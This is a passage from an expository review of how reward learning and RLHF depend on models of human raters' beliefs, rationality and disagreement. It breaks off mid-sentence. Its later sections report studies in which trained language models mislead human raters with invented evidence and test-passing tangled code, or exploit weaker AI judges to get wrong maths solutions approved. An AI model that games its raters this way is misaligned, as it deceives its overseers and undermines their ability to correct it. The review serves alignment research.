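The NumPy example has no ambiguity, so an AI with the right model of the rater's beliefs learns to install quietly, whether the rater is trusting or sceptical. Lang and colleagues' original installation example is ambiguous because a successful installation prints the same message whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The AI can therefore learn only a weighted average of the rewards for the two kinds of success from the feedback. It could assign a huge reward to successes with errors suppressed, and so learn to suppress errors even with a perfect model of the rater.

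Standard RLHF never found the best behaviour in the four test cases across the two examples, while the version that modelled the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback was still ambiguous. They also construct a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF does. Modelling the rater's beliefs correctly therefore does not guarantee an improvement if the rater has seen too little.

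The model of the person's beliefs will also be somewhat wrong. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the model causes only a limited error in the inferred return:

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

Here G̃ is the inferred return function, and ρ is an upper limit on the size of the error in the beliefs. Q depends on the beliefs and is large when they come close to leaving some ambiguity, so the bound can be too loose to be useful when it is most needed.

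The bound is the same whether the AI overestimates or underestimates the rater's trust. If the rater's true q is 0.9 and the AI assumes 0.95, it puts the value of a successful installation at 3.47 instead of 4. If it assumes 0.85, it puts the value at 4.59. Either way, it still correctly decides not to try. A larger underestimate can change that decision. If the AI assumes any q below 0.75, it concludes that the rater must value success very highly to give +3 to such a doubtful log, and it starts attempting installations that lose 1 on average. Overestimating the rater's trust does no such harm here, but if installations were worth attempting, it could lead the AI to undervalue success and turn them down.

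Designers can also give people a better view. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing many cheap ratings based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on full information, or letting the rater ask the AI what happened. The second option requires a way to get truthful answers about what the AI knows, which they describe as a separate hard problem.

### Assuming the person saw too little

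An AI can also underestimate what its overseer saw. Suppose the rater reads complete logs, including all errors, and correctly rates successes at +4 and failures at −6. The AI wrongly assumes that the rater sees only whether the agent tried, and guesses a 50% chance of success. Under that assumption, the rater can't tell successes from failures, so the AI treats the 10-point gap in ratings as noise. It learns only that 0.5x + 0.5y = −1, where x is the value of success and y is the value of failure. The true values satisfy this equation, but so do x = −6 and y = 4.

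The AI has correctly learned that attempts aren't worthwhile on average, but it doesn't treat complaints about failures as evidence that failures are worse than successes. If the agent could check the computer first and raise the success rate to 90%, trying would be worth +3. An AI that values successes and failures equally at −1 sees no benefit in checking, so it never tries. As when a robot underestimates a person's choice set, the AI hasn't ruled out the true reward, but its prior determines what it does.

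Lang and colleagues' theorem about deceptive inflation and overjustification covers the other error, in which the AI assumes the person saw everything. Their robustness result covers this one, but only when the AI is slightly wrong about what the person believed. Here the AI is badly wrong, because it thinks the rater is guessing when the rater is certain of the outcome.

The two errors differ in how easily a designer could notice them. If the AI assumes a rater can't tell successes from failures, it predicts an even split between them, so a consistent preference for successes shows that its model of the rater is wrong. When the AI assumes the rater saw a failure that was actually hidden, nothing in the ratings contradicts it. The rater gives hidden failures the same +3 as successes, just as someone who didn't mind hidden failures would. The designer would have to find out separately what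 the rater saw. This seems a good reason to worry more about overestimating a rater's view, although noticing an underestimate still requires someone to check the model's fit and not dismiss the mismatch as noise.

An AI that isn't sure what the person saw can average over the possibilities. Lang and colleagues consider an AI that knows only how likely each event is to produce each observation. It can still recover the true return if the person updates their beliefs by Bayes' theorem, rules nothing out in advance, and sees what amounts to a noisy version of events. The last condition fails if the pattern of observations for one event is an average of the patterns for two others, even when all three patterns are different. The AI then can't separate the value of that event from the values of the other two, however much feedback it gets.

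### Covering many possible limits

All of this assumes the designer can write down a person's beliefs about everything that might have happened, which is infeasible for any complicated task. Lang and Forré replace these beliefs with a list of features. For a piece of code, the features might include a security vulnerability, a syntax error, a simple design, or valid output. The person assigns each feature a value, and their rating is the sum of the values of the features they believe are present.

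In one example, a rater reviews four pieces of code and fails to notice that one has a vulnerability. Since the rater never believes they have seen a vulnerability, their ratings contain no information about whether they would mind one. Even a reward function that rewards vulnerabilities would fit the ratings perfectly. Lang and Forré then add a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that the rater does notice. Suppose the rater gives the code with the unnoticed vulnerability a 3 and the new code a −7, and believes the two are otherwise the same. An AI that knows which vulnerability the rater noticed can infer that the rater values a vulnerability at −10, and correct the first rating to −7. It is enough for the rater to notice each kind of problem some of the time.

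The AI still has to know what the rater noticed. Lang and Forré relax this requirement with covering. One model of a person covers another if, for every set of values in the second model, some set of values in the first gives the same true returns and the same ratings. A covering model can be more flexible than the true one, so the designer doesn't need to know exactly which limits the person has. If a model covers the true one and leaves no ambiguity, any set of its values that fits the ratings gives the true return. However, a covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one.

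The installation example can show both the benefit and the price. Suppose the designer doesn't know whether a rater who sees a clean log thinks success has a probability of 0.9 or 0.5. They can split the value of success into two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the value of failure into y₁ and y₂, and model the rating of a clean log as

0.9x₁ + 0.1y₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5y₂

If the rater is trusting, all the value is in the first pair, and if they are sceptical, it is all in the second. An even split corresponds to a trust level of 0.7, and other splits to other levels. If the rater also sees some logs with visible errors, which get −6, and some that prove success, which get +4, then y₁ + y₂ must be −6 and x₁ + x₂ must be 4. The AI can then learn what success and failure are worth without learning how trusting the rater is. If no logs prove success, the AI can't learn what a success is worth unless it already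 knows how trusting the rater is, because a success could be worth 4 to a trusting rater or 12 to a sceptical one.

In a case this small, covering just means relying on the unambiguous logs. Still, it lets the designer avoid guessing whether people see more or less than they seem to, if the feedback is varied enough to make up for the extra flexibility. Knowing what people care about can also help. Lang and Forré describe a rater who watches a robot hand press a button on a small grid but can see the grid only from one side. The feedback is ambiguous if any position might matter to the rater, but not if the AI assumes the rater doesn't care whether the whole scene is turned or mirrored.

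For real tasks, Lang and Forré suggest building the covering model from a large AI model, using its internal representations as the features. They hope that human concepts correspond to simple combinations of these features. Work on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, provides some evidence for this. The designer would train a simple linear reward on the model's representation of what the rater saw, then apply it to the representation of what really happened. In the easiest case, where the rater understands what they see but doesn't see everything, this is standard RLHF except that, during training, the reward model receives only what the person saw.

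A rater who reads everything but misunderstands some of it is harder to represent. Lang and Forré propose prompting the AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model that might have similar blind spots. They call this part of the proposal speculative and haven't tested it. A prompt may change what a model writes without changing its internal representations in the same way. Their theorem also requires the covering to be exact, and they leave the approximate case to future work.

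### What the rater expects the agent to do next

Even a rater who saw everything the AI did may judge it partly by what they believe it can do reliably. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. Someone who watches the car drive safely along the cliff may still prefer the longer road if they doubt the car could do it again.

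In one experiment, three groups of 46 people compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each pair showed one faster drive and one more cautious drive, both legal. Before the comparisons, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift between lanes and crash, and the third watched nothing. People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the one that had watched nothing. The analysis included only answers people were extremely confident about, so the effect on ordinary ratings could be different.

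An AI that ignored such expectations could mistake doubts about the car's skill for a dislike of speed. It would then keep driving slowly after it had become good enough to drive faster.

Dandekar and colleagues also simulated raters who were wrong about an agent's skill. The agent crossed a grid with a large reward at the goal and large penalties at two cliffs, and made random moves at a rate that the rater might misjudge. The agent usually did best when the rater's belief was accurate, but underestimating its skill could do more harm than overestimating it. When the agent made no random moves, raters who thought half its moves were random reduced its average return from 7.92 to 3.47. When half its moves were random, raters who thought none were reduced the return only from −7.36 to −8.45. In all four conditions, raters who assumed a flawless agent came within about 1.1 points of the best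 result. The difference in harm may depend on the layout of the grid, and the theoretical limit that Dandekar and colleagues derive for the loss is the same whether raters overestimate or underestimate the agent. They recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of rating.

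## Measuring the overseer's ability instead of guessing it

A designer who could measure a person's ability would not have to choose between overestimating and underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues tried this for the rationality coefficient β and needed only a small amount of data when they knew the person's goal. A robot inferring a reward usually doesn't know the goal, so the measurement depends on assumptions that the person's behaviour can't confirm.

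### Fitting β to a known goal

Ghosal and colleagues give a person a reward function and watch how well the person pursues it. They use four randomly chosen rewards and ask for feedback five times on each. Because the designer knows the reward and the options, β is the only unknown in the Boltzmann formula. The designer picks the value that makes the person's choices most probable:

β̂ = the β that maximises Σ [ β · rᵢ(cᵢ) − ln Σ exp(β · rᵢ(c)) ]

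The outer sum runs over the queries, and the inner sum runs over the options c in each query. The reward the person was pursuing in query i is rᵢ, and the option they chose is cᵢ. In the user study, the researchers tested each of the five rewards with a β fitted to the other four.

Suppose we tell someone that a full cup is worth 1 and an empty cup 0, then ask them to choose between the two 20 times. If they choose correctly k times, the formula gives β̂ = ln(k/(20 − k)). That is 1.1 for 15 correct answers, 2.2 for 18, and infinity for 20. Someone with a true β of 3 answers correctly 95% of the time, so they have a 38% chance of a perfect score. A robot that took an infinite β literally would rule out the true reward at the person's next mistake. Ghosal and colleagues' advice to err on the low side is therefore still useful after measuring β, at least when the test is short and easy.

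Giving someone a goal can also be difficult. Ghosal and colleagues say their method assumes that a designer can "incept" a reward into a person's head. That is easy when the reward is points on a grid, but much harder when it is a standard for good essays. Some activities already have a goal that everyone knows. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a tennis player serving, who earns 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. If researchers take that reward as known and restrict what the player might plausibly believe, they can estimate those beliefs from the player's choices.

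The larger problem is that the result may not carry over to other tasks. A calibration task needs an answer the designer already knows, but people's feedback matters most on tasks where nobody has the answer. Suppose a code reviewer picks the better of two short programs 95% of the time, but only 60% of the time when the programs are long. A robot that uses the β from the short programs shifts its log-odds by 2.9 after each choice between long ones, instead of the correct 0.4, so it gives each judgment about seven times too much weight. Such measurements will probably tend to overestimate people, because designers can only write answer keys for work that someone can check.

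### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a robot cannot learn both a person's reward and their mistakes from the person's behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function R and a "planner" p, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. The robot sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

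Behaviour alone can't rule out any reward, because for any behaviour we can define a planner that produces it whatever the reward is. Paired with any reward, that planner explains the behaviour perfectly.

A planner that ignores the person's wishes is absurd, but one that acts on them causes the same problem. A perfect optimiser of R behaves exactly like a perfect anti-optimiser of −R, because the best action under R is the worst action under −R. Someone who always carries the cup level may want to keep the coffee and have excellent control, or may want to spill it and fail every time. The Boltzmann formula has the same symmetry, because reversing the signs of both β and r leaves their product unchanged. A robot that uses the formula avoids the problem only because its designer requires β to be positive, which assumes that people do better than chance at getting what they want.

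More data doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the robot knows what the person would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both signs adds almost nothing to the program, so the explanations with R and −R are about equally simple. In one of the simplest explanations, the person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment and never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a real person would be longer, because it would have to explain details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This last step is a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone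 could design one in which the sensible account is very short.

Cautious behaviour offers limited protection when every reward is possible. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever the robot does, its regret under some reward will be at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose a robot has to carry the cup and knows only that the person wants it either full or empty. To minimise its worst-case loss, it should spill half, losing 0.5 under either reward.

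Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot needs "normative assumptions", which it can't derive from observation. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about who is behaving irrationally. Calibration needs one too. It shows how a person's planner handles four known rewards, but not how it would handle a fifth, so the designer has to assume that β stays the same. That assumption failed for Ghosal and colleagues' simulated optimists, even on the same grid.

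Even a robot that assumes people are sensible can be unable to detect a bias. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a person who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, but misperceives some of them. Suppose two restaurants serve good meals 80% and 40% of the time, and the person mistakes half of all bad meals for good ones. They experience success rates of 90% and 70%, so their visits follow exactly the same probabilities as those of an unbiased person whose restaurants really are that good. A robot that sees only the visits can't do better than chance at telling the two people apart.

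Intervening can help detect confirmation bias, in which people discount bad results more heavily the surer they are of an option. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the observer makes a favoured option fail enough times in a row, an unbiased person will almost certainly abandon it, while a biased person who was confident enough at the start will almost certainly stay. The test can't detect a person who overlooks some successes but notices every failure, because they notice forced failures just as an unbiased person would. It also requires a designer willing to make things go wrong for users on purpose.

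### How far a small error can spread

No measurement will be exact, so it matters how much harm a small error can do. In their pessimistic theorem, Hong and colleagues show that when a person chooses from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a squared error in the reward of more than half the maximum.

In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter θ determines whether they prefer low numbers or high ones. The robot sees the person choose 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but people with such a low θ are a billion times more likely to choose from a tiny interval around 1 than the robot's model predicts. If the interval is narrow enough, they still almost never choose from it, so the model is nearly perfect on average but wrong about the one choice the robot saw. The theorem holds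 for any model the robot might assume, so underestimating what the overseer can express gives a designer no more protection against this kind of error than overestimating it.

The optimistic theorem requires log-concavity (roughly, that people never come to like an option less as its reward rises) and gives the bound

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[ KL(person ‖ model) ]

Here θ̃ is the inferred reward parameter and θ* is the true one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model predicts the person's choices, and c measures how sharply the choice probabilities respond to the reward.

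The KL term can grow much larger when the robot overestimates β than when it underestimates it. Suppose a person with a true β of 1 chooses between options worth 1 and 0. The divergence is 0.07 if the robot assumes a β of 0.2, and 0.11 if it assumes the person chooses at random. It rises to 0.77 for an assumed β of 5 and 2.1 for a β of 10, and it keeps growing as the assumed β increases. An underestimate can never push it above the logarithm of the number of options. However, this bound doesn't prove that the robot should guess low, because c also shrinks towards zero as the assumed β does.

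Log-concavity can fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is the best move when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. In their experiments, however, better models consistently led to better inferences. Ten people played a moon-landing game, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate these people, then moved the robot's model in steps from a near-perfect pilot towards the imitation, and the error in the inferred reward fell. This was a fairly easy test because the robot had only one number to infer, the position of the pad.

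In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to measuring the error by the distance between reward parameters, because two rewards with tiny values can be close together and still rank every course of action in opposite orders. They compare rewards by the rankings they produce instead, and find that an arbitrarily small error about how the person discounts the future can be very harmful.

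For example, suppose a reward function gives 99 for entering a room and subtracts 100 for leaving at the next step. A visit is worth nothing to a person whose discount rate is 0.99, meaning that they value each step at 0.99 of the one before. To someone whose rate is 0.98, each visit is worth 1. Multiplying both amounts by a thousand makes each visit worth 1,000 to the second person and still nothing to the first. A robot that has the rate slightly wrong can therefore badly misinterpret the person's behaviour. Skalse and Abate note that a designer might avoid such cases by restricting the candidate rewards, provided that the true reward is still among them.

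Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), does give a reason to avoid the most extreme overestimate. A robot that assumes people behave optimally tolerates no error in that assumption, whereas one that uses the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds of error if it only needs to find the best behaviour.

### Learning from mistakes

A designer who knows how a person goes wrong may learn more from that person than from someone who makes no mistakes. *Human irrationality* shows this with simulated drivers merging into traffic. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars however much they like speed. One who plans only three steps ahead will leave the road to overtake if they like speed enough. A robot needs 2 bits to identify which of four possible rewards a driver has. It gained about 1 bit from the short-sighted driver and 0.006 bits from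 the one who planned further ahead.

Noise can be informative for a similar reason. A perfect chooser always takes the better of two options, whether they prefer it slightly or strongly. A noisy chooser makes more mistakes when the preference is slight, so their error rate shows how strong the preference is. The researchers simulated eight kinds of irrationality in 20 randomly generated environments. At the right strength and with enough data, seven of the eight gave the robot more information than perfect rationality did.

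These gains require a roughly correct model of the person's bias. When the robot treated biased people as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In many cases it did better than under this noisy-rational assumption if it knew the type of bias but had the strength wrong, or even if it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. A designer with a limited budget for studying people may gain more from learning which mistakes they make than from estimating how many. All the people in these experiments were simulated, so it isn't clear how often real biases would be this revealing.

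### Noticing that the model is wrong

A robot can also check its model of a person by comparing its predictions with what the person does. When the clumsy person spills three quarters of the coffee five times in a row, a robot that thinks they could have spilled any amount becomes almost certain that they want a spill. But under the robot's model, someone who wanted a spill would have emptied the cup 71% of the time, so the chance of never doing so in five attempts is only 0.2%. The other explanation, that they wanted the coffee, fits just as badly, because they would then have kept the cup full 71% of the time.

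When every candidate reward predicts the person's behaviour poorly, the robot's assumptions about the person are probably wrong. Bayes' theorem won't reveal this, because it only compares the candidates with one another. The designer has to add a separate check and decide how surprising the behaviour must be before the robot stops and asks. Freedman and colleagues' warning sign, an action to which the robot assigned zero probability, is clearer but rarer. It can't occur within the Boltzmann model's choice set, because the model gives every action there some probability.

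The check works less well on a robot that underestimates people's options. If the robot thinks the person could only have spilled three quarters, it predicts all five demonstrations perfectly and has no reason to doubt this until the person does something else. Overestimating a person's options is therefore easier to detect than underestimating them, but the opposite was true for estimates of what a rater saw.

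The check misses some mistakes completely. A robot could have noticed that no reward explained the behavior of Ghosal and colleagues' extreme optimists, but it would have noticed nothing wrong with their extremely short-sighted people.

The bounds that Kim and colleagues place on how far a demonstrator falls short can also be wrong without anyone noticing. A bound that eliminates every reward is obviously too strict, but in the cup example a somewhat looser one eliminates only the true reward, and nothing looks wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that designers who don't know the right bound should start with a loose one and tighten it while monitoring the results, but in the cup example this would eliminate the true reward first.

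### Choosing questions when the candidates are incomplete

Once a robot knows that it is missing something, it can ask, but a wrong model also distorts its choice of questions. Robots often pick the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one whose answer they expect to reduce their uncertainty most. For example, a robot that starts from even odds and assumes a β of 5 expects 0.94 bits from asking a person to compare a full and an empty cup. If the person's β is really 1, the answer carries only 0.16 bits. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) addresses this general problem by treating the choice of question as a game against an imaginary opponent, who may distort the model up to a fixed limit. The experimenter picks the question that does best against the worst distortion. The designer still has to set the limit, which means guessing how wrong the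 model might be.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot starts with a diagnosis of which features the person taught poorly. It keeps what it learned about the features they taught well, erases its belief about those they taught badly, and assumes that irrelevant features hardly matter. It then asks mainly about what it erased. In simulations, this improved the learned reward over standard questioning by an average of 13.0% after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case. It also helped in a study with twelve people, as did telling them which feature to focus on, but the researchers gave the robot a correct diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis makes the robot discard good evidence. In simulations where the person had taught only one feature poorly, telling them to focus on it eventually made the results worse, because their answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others.

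The method also assumes that the robot's list contains every feature that matters. In the simulations in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a robot needed 958 random questions to predict a person's preferences with 10% error, but only 413 when it chose its questions with the best of the methods tested. When the reward model was too simple to represent the person's preferences, however, its accuracy levelled off. For example, if a robot can't represent the distance between a coffee cup and a laptop, its owner could answer any number of comparisons without teaching it to keep the two apart.

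## Human raters in RLHF

Developers use human raters mostly for tasks that have no answer key, such as judging whether a chatbot's reply is helpful. They then use the ratings to train the model, so if they misjudge the raters, that error affects what the model learns.

According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), human raters in RLHF rank several outputs by a criterion such as harmfulness. If several people ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings, for example by majority vote, before training a reward model on them.

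Instructions to raters are often vague. OpenAI told the raters for InstructGPT, a 2022 model, to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater can't tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own opinion.

Training nonetheless treats the rater's answer as a measurement of preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists three assumptions behind this: the rater has a preference, the task captures that preference, and combining the answers recovers the truth when raters disagree.

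### Stand-in, witness or authority

What counts as a rater's mistake depends on the job the developer has given them. Coyne describes three jobs, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

Raters can play one of three roles. In the first, they answer as the developer would. OpenAI's researchers said that InstructGPT was aligned to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In the second, raters provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Anthropic came closer to this in 2022, when it let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. In the third, raters have some authority to decide how the system should behave because they are a representative sample of the public, and Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature.

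Suppose a rater approves a joke that the developer finds offensive. If the rater is standing in for the developer, the approval is a mistake, and the developer can overrule it. If the rater is reporting community standards, it is a mistake only if most people would be offended. If the rater is part of a panel with authority, the developer's disagreement is not evidence of a mistake. The process can still go wrong if the panel doesn't represent the public or the rater had no real opinion about the joke.

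A rater who stands in for the developer is "limited" if they don't know what the developer wants, while a rater who acts as a witness is limited if they are badly informed. A developer who discounts a good witness loses evidence, but one who discounts a panel with authority overrules the people it was supposed to obey.

Coyne argues that some combinations make no sense, such as giving raters independent authority while removing those who disagree with the developer. He warns that a company could appear to hand responsibility to its raters while keeping most of the control. He recommends splitting the rating task into parts and choosing the raters' role in each. For example, a developer might ask specialists whether a medical answer is true and a representative panel whether its tone is acceptable.

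### Noise and lasting disagreement

Raters who often disagree can still produce a reliable average. In *TasteBench* (2026), untrained tasters of food products barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.077 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The median taster ranked two products in the same order as the rest of the panel 65% of the time. But much of the individual variation was random, so averaging removed it and left a fairly stable panel ranking, with a reliability of 0.825 when the researchers compared one half of the panel with the other.

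Averaging can't remove an error that most raters share. If each of 101 raters independently has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if that chance falls to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Adding raters makes the majority's answer more predictable, whether or not it is correct.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found lasting disagreement among specialists. After a 90-minute session to agree on how to use the rating scales, three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health problems. The eight 5-point scales covered matters such as empathy and the severity of possible harm. Reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation (roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real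 differences between the replies), ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the scales. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies involving suicide, self-harm or hallucinations than about those involving ADHD.

The least reliable scale measured whether a reply made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2, including 96% of those that a more lenient colleague gave a 4. In interviews, the strict psychiatrist said a reply earned a high mark only if it reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard.

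These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary RLHF, because the measure counts a difference in strictness as disagreement. A rater who scores every reply one point lower than a colleague does would still choose the same reply in a comparison. However, a psychiatrist who gives almost every reply a 2 would express few preferences on that scale.

Averaging the ratings of all three psychiatrists raised the overall reliability from 0.27 to 0.53, and the standard formula predicts 0.79 for ten similar raters. But that average would still be a compromise between different clinical philosophies and wouldn't settle the dispute between them. Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how common each philosophy is.

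Ghafouri and colleagues looked at whether raters agree with themselves. In one extreme case, from the PRISM dataset, a rater scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, from the PluriHarms dataset, a rater scored two versions of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0 for harmfulness. In 70.8% of 281 pairs of ratings of prompts with the same meaning, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other on the 100-point scale. In 16.7%, they were more than 30 points apart.

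Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no preference to report. They examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had scored identical content at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference, as with the greeting, and 14 to people forming a preference on the spot. When raters have no preference, those treated as witnesses have nothing to report, and a panel treated as an authority has made no decision to follow.

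The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters also gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't prove that the consistent raters were right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the gap in ratings.

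Careful discussion can help raters agree when they share a goal. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals. Researchers in groups of four first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement with researchers from the other pair was 53% before the discussion. Afterwards it was 68%, counting only preferences the researcher held with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

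Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. For the 92 remaining pairs, they estimated that another researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time. A more common measure gave 83% but covered only 50 of the pairs. Both figures come from pairs selected for being clear, so agreement on an ordinary pair of proposals is probably lower.

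Even experts with an answer key make mistakes. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues tested AI models on research problems in theoretical physics that experts had already solved. They first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong, then found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, all those answers turned out to be right, and the model had failed only one problem in its main test. If the original solutions had been used to assign rewards in training, they would have penalised correct answers.

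The physicists could settle the matter because they could redo the calculation, and they had a reason to check because the model's answer differed from theirs. If a model had made the same error as an expert, nobody would have had a reason to check.

### What training does with raters' mistakes

Before training, some of a model's answers happen to exploit raters' weaknesses. Training makes the answers that raters approve more common, so mistakes that raters miss become more common too.

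Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with real people. Their language models answered questions about long passages, arguing for each answer, and wrote short programs. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from a chatbot comparison site. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed their two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually ran a few simple tests.

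Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups approved wrong work more often after training. For questions, the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The models' accuracy on the tasks barely changed. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed every test people thought to run.

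A later check casts doubt on how much this reveals about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the software had cut the passages so short that the trained model couldn't work out the answers to about 86–88% of the questions. The reward models weren't given the passages at all, so they couldn't have recognised the right answer.

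Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting its reward. They repeated only the experiment with the general reward model, and they did so without human evaluators. They also found that the software had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't rerun the programming task.

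In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues wrote that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate real raters, who have no time to check long articles. This is a fair description of some rating work, but their evaluators had the passage for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. The experiment is therefore better evidence about training with a reward that can't detect the truth than about how often normal training misleads people.

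*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studied how fast a model learns to exploit a judge. It used language models as judges in place of people. Two small models learned to solve grade-school maths problems. The judge saw each solution but not the correct answer, and its approval was the reward. The table below gives the results for the larger model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. At the start, the cut-off for approval let through 80% of the correct solutions.

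| Source of the reward | Wrong solutions approved at first | Wrong solutions approved late in training | Problems solved at first | Problems solved after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 56% | 98% | 61% | 43% |
| Judge with 3 billion | 36% | 78% | 61% | 59% |
| Judge with 7 billion | 22% | 54% | 61% | 61% |
| The correct answers | – | – | 61% | 65% |

The model took about 21 training steps to overcome half of the smallest judge's remaining resistance to wrong solutions, about 37 with the middle judge and 90 with the largest. The wrong solutions were usually fluent. In one that the largest judge approved, every step was correct except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

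Wang's results give some reason to doubt that a judge is safe as long as it is sufficiently more capable than the model it judges, as some researchers expect. The amount of exploitation tracked the judge's own accuracy, and in one planned comparison the judge with the bigger lead over its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner. With only 12 combinations of model and judge, the study can't formally separate the effect of the judge's accuracy from that of its lead. It also didn't include a judge much weaker than its model, which is the case that most worries people about future systems. Human raters may notice a trick after seeing it repeatedly, but these judges couldn't because they didn't learn during the experiment.

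Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, apply the same reasoning to AI systems that do safety research. They argue that the errors that survive human review will mostly be those reviewers are least able to catch. Suppose a report contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and each review catches an obvious error 90% of the time and a subtle one 10% of the time. The first review catches 74 errors and leaves 26, of which 18 are subtle. A second, equally careful review catches only 9 of those 26, whereas someone who assumed the first review's 74% catch rate would expect about 19.

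Training on the reviewers' approval would teach the model to make fewer of the errors they punish, but it could keep making the rest. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes and to produce more work than people can check closely. Human researchers have the same blind spots, but most sciences eventually correct their errors when later experiments fail. Bowkis and colleagues say that AI safety can't rely on this, because the experiment that exposes an error might be the release of a dangerous system. They have no direct measurements for this part of their case, which is about future systems.

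### Modest loss or severe failure

Researchers disagree about how bad the outcome could get. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue, discusses AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that an AI would kill people if it perfectly learned and maximised the rewards they assign. One speaker doubts this, arguing that a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should lose some value where it is wrong, and that the AI should also learn some real concern for good work because raters often reward it. The speaker also suggests that a huge number of varied examples might leave no important part of human values undefined.

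The other speaker agrees that a slightly wrong reward is harmless if it is only slightly wrong everywhere. A short calculation confirms this. Let f(x) be the true value of an outcome x, and let a(x) be its rating, which is never off by more than C. If x* is the truly best outcome and x̂ is the one with the highest rating, then

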